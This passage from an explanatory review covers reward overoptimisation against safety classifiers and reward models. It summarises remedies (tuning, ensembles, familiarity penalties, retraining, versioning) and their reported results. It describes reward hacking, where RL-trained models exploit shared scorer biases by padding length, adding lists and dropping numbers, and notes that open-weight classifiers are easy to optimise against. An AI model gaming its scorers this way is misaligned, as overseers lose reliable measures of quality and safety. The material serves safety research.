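In Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic test, where the proxy erred only in the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the chosen λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n at roughly 50 samples or more. They also tested all three of their sampling methods with trained proxies and a gold reward model. Tuning found the peak in the gold score when there was one, and returned the original model when the proxy always conflicted with the gold score. None of these tests used human ratings of safety.

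The main difficulty in using HedgeTune is obtaining the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as a judge or a more powerful reward model could supply them, but the result then depends on that model's accuracy. If people label the texts instead, a random sample will include too few with high classifier scores. A sample of 1,000 contains about one text from the top 0.1%, the range that matters most for best-of-1,000. The labelled set should therefore include extra texts from that range, weighted to correct for the oversampling. HedgeTune also assumes that true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger, which isn't guaranteed for every scorer.

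### Ensembles of scorers

An ensemble combines several scorers so that an error made by only one has less influence. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

The researchers measured quality with a seven-billion-parameter reward model. With best-of-n, quality did not decline when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, even at 12,500 samples. It did decline with the plain average when 25% of the training labels were wrong. All three methods improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced the decline, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL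 penalty, with a twentieth of the weight that a single model needed.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They trained on human preference data and also examined the outputs by hand. In a summarisation task with best-of-n, text chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's text 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. But after reinforcement learning against the separately pretrained ensemble, about half of the answers in the helpfulness task contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, and those optimised for factual accuracy left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so combining their scores didn't help. The win rates came from model judges, and the tasks did not include safety.

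*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising against a growing ensemble of unbiased scorers leads to the right behaviour, but that if the scorers share a bias, it leads to behaviour optimised for that bias.

In the earlier example of drawing texts until one passes a classifier, 14% of the accepted texts were harmful. If a text must pass three such classifiers with independent errors, the figure drops to about 0.2%. If the three miss exactly the same harmful texts but raise false alarms independently, it is about 15%. In both cases, the share of harmless texts rejected rises from 5% to 14%.

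Safety classifiers are easier to combine than reward models trained on comparisons. Those reward models can differ by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the lowest or median of their scores is meaningless without an adjustment. Eisenstein and colleagues note that scorers trained on labels for individual texts, such as toxicity labels, don't have this problem.

Running several scorers also takes more compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three output layers to one shared reward model. A larger reward model scored text optimised against this setup about as highly as text optimised against three separate models. But output layers on one shared model probably make many of the same errors, a problem that separate pretraining reduces.

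### Penalising unfamiliar text

Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, lowers the score of any text that looks unusual to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on text unlike its training examples, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

cautious score = reward − λ × (prediction error)².

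The training examples are the language model's own responses, which stand in for the reward model's training data. Collecting them requires prompts but no human labels.

With 512 samples per question, caution raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. Although the network had been trained only on GSM8K questions, caution also raised accuracy from 8.5% to 10.1% on harder problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on mixed reasoning tasks. On the mixed tasks, however, choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model gave 22.1%, twice the accuracy of combining the two. A reward model can therefore be so unreliable that using it lowers accuracy even with caution.

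Larger versions of the network predicted the reward model's representations more accurately but led to slightly worse answers, apparently because they could also predict unusual text. Predicting the output of a random network instead worked much less well, with a best accuracy of 74.9% at 512 samples.

Yu and colleagues judged answers by their correctness. They expect the method to work for safety too but did not test it there. It would probably reject the repetitive or garbled text that a strong search can produce, but it may miss a politely worded threat that looks like ordinary text. It might also penalise harmless text in dialects that the language model rarely writes. Because it needs the scorer's internal representations, it works with an open classifier but not with Perspective or the OpenAI Moderation API.

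### Retraining the classifier

The remedies so far leave the classifier's errors in place, but a developer can correct some of them by having people label optimised text and adding those labels to the training data. This concentrates the labels on the kind of text that optimisation selects. If the top 5% of texts by score are worthless, labelling 1,000 randomly chosen texts covers about 50 from that group, while labelling 1,000 best-of-20 outputs covers about 640.

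Retraining the classifier could address both kinds of error. Labels on flagged text would correct false alarms, such as the high scores Welbl and colleagues found for harmless sentences about gay people, and labels on text that passed would correct misses. The developer still needs to include ordinary text in the training data, so that the classifier doesn't get worse at its original task, and to keep a separate set of labelled texts for the next audit.

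This argument is about where the labels fall and is not a result from human ratings. Yu and colleagues doubt that this kind of improvement can fully solve the problem, because nobody can list every way to exploit a scorer. After each round, a new search may find different errors, so the earlier audit no longer applies.

### Updating without losing comparability

Classifiers need updates for other reasons too, because slurs and coded language change. But each update makes new scores incomparable with old ones, as the silent retraining of Perspective showed. Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for the tools that replace it:

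| Requirement | What it asks of the tool or its maintainers |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric behind every evaluation, and fix a version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Accept the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
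| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and annotation rules to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Audit continuously, and publish the findings and the changes made in response |
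| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder's exit ends the service |

Versioning eases the conflict between updating and comparability, because maintainers can release a new version while keeping the old one available. Hartmann and colleagues cite EleutherAI's evaluation software for language models as a working example. Its contributors raise a test's version number after any change that would affect results, and add a date and a description. When a safety classifier is updated, researchers could score the same texts with both versions and have people rate a sample of the texts whose scores changed most. The ratings would show whether the new version is closer to human judgement.

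According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. Until one does, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights. They wrote a position paper and did not test whether tools that met the ten requirements would match human judgement more closely.

Open weights also make a classifier easier to optimise against, because anyone can compute its gradients and query it without limit. Keeping a tool separate from what it evaluates is therefore especially important for steering. A developer could optimise against one fixed version of the classifier and evaluate with a scorer trained on different labels. But if many developers chose their methods by that second scorer, it would gradually become a target as well.
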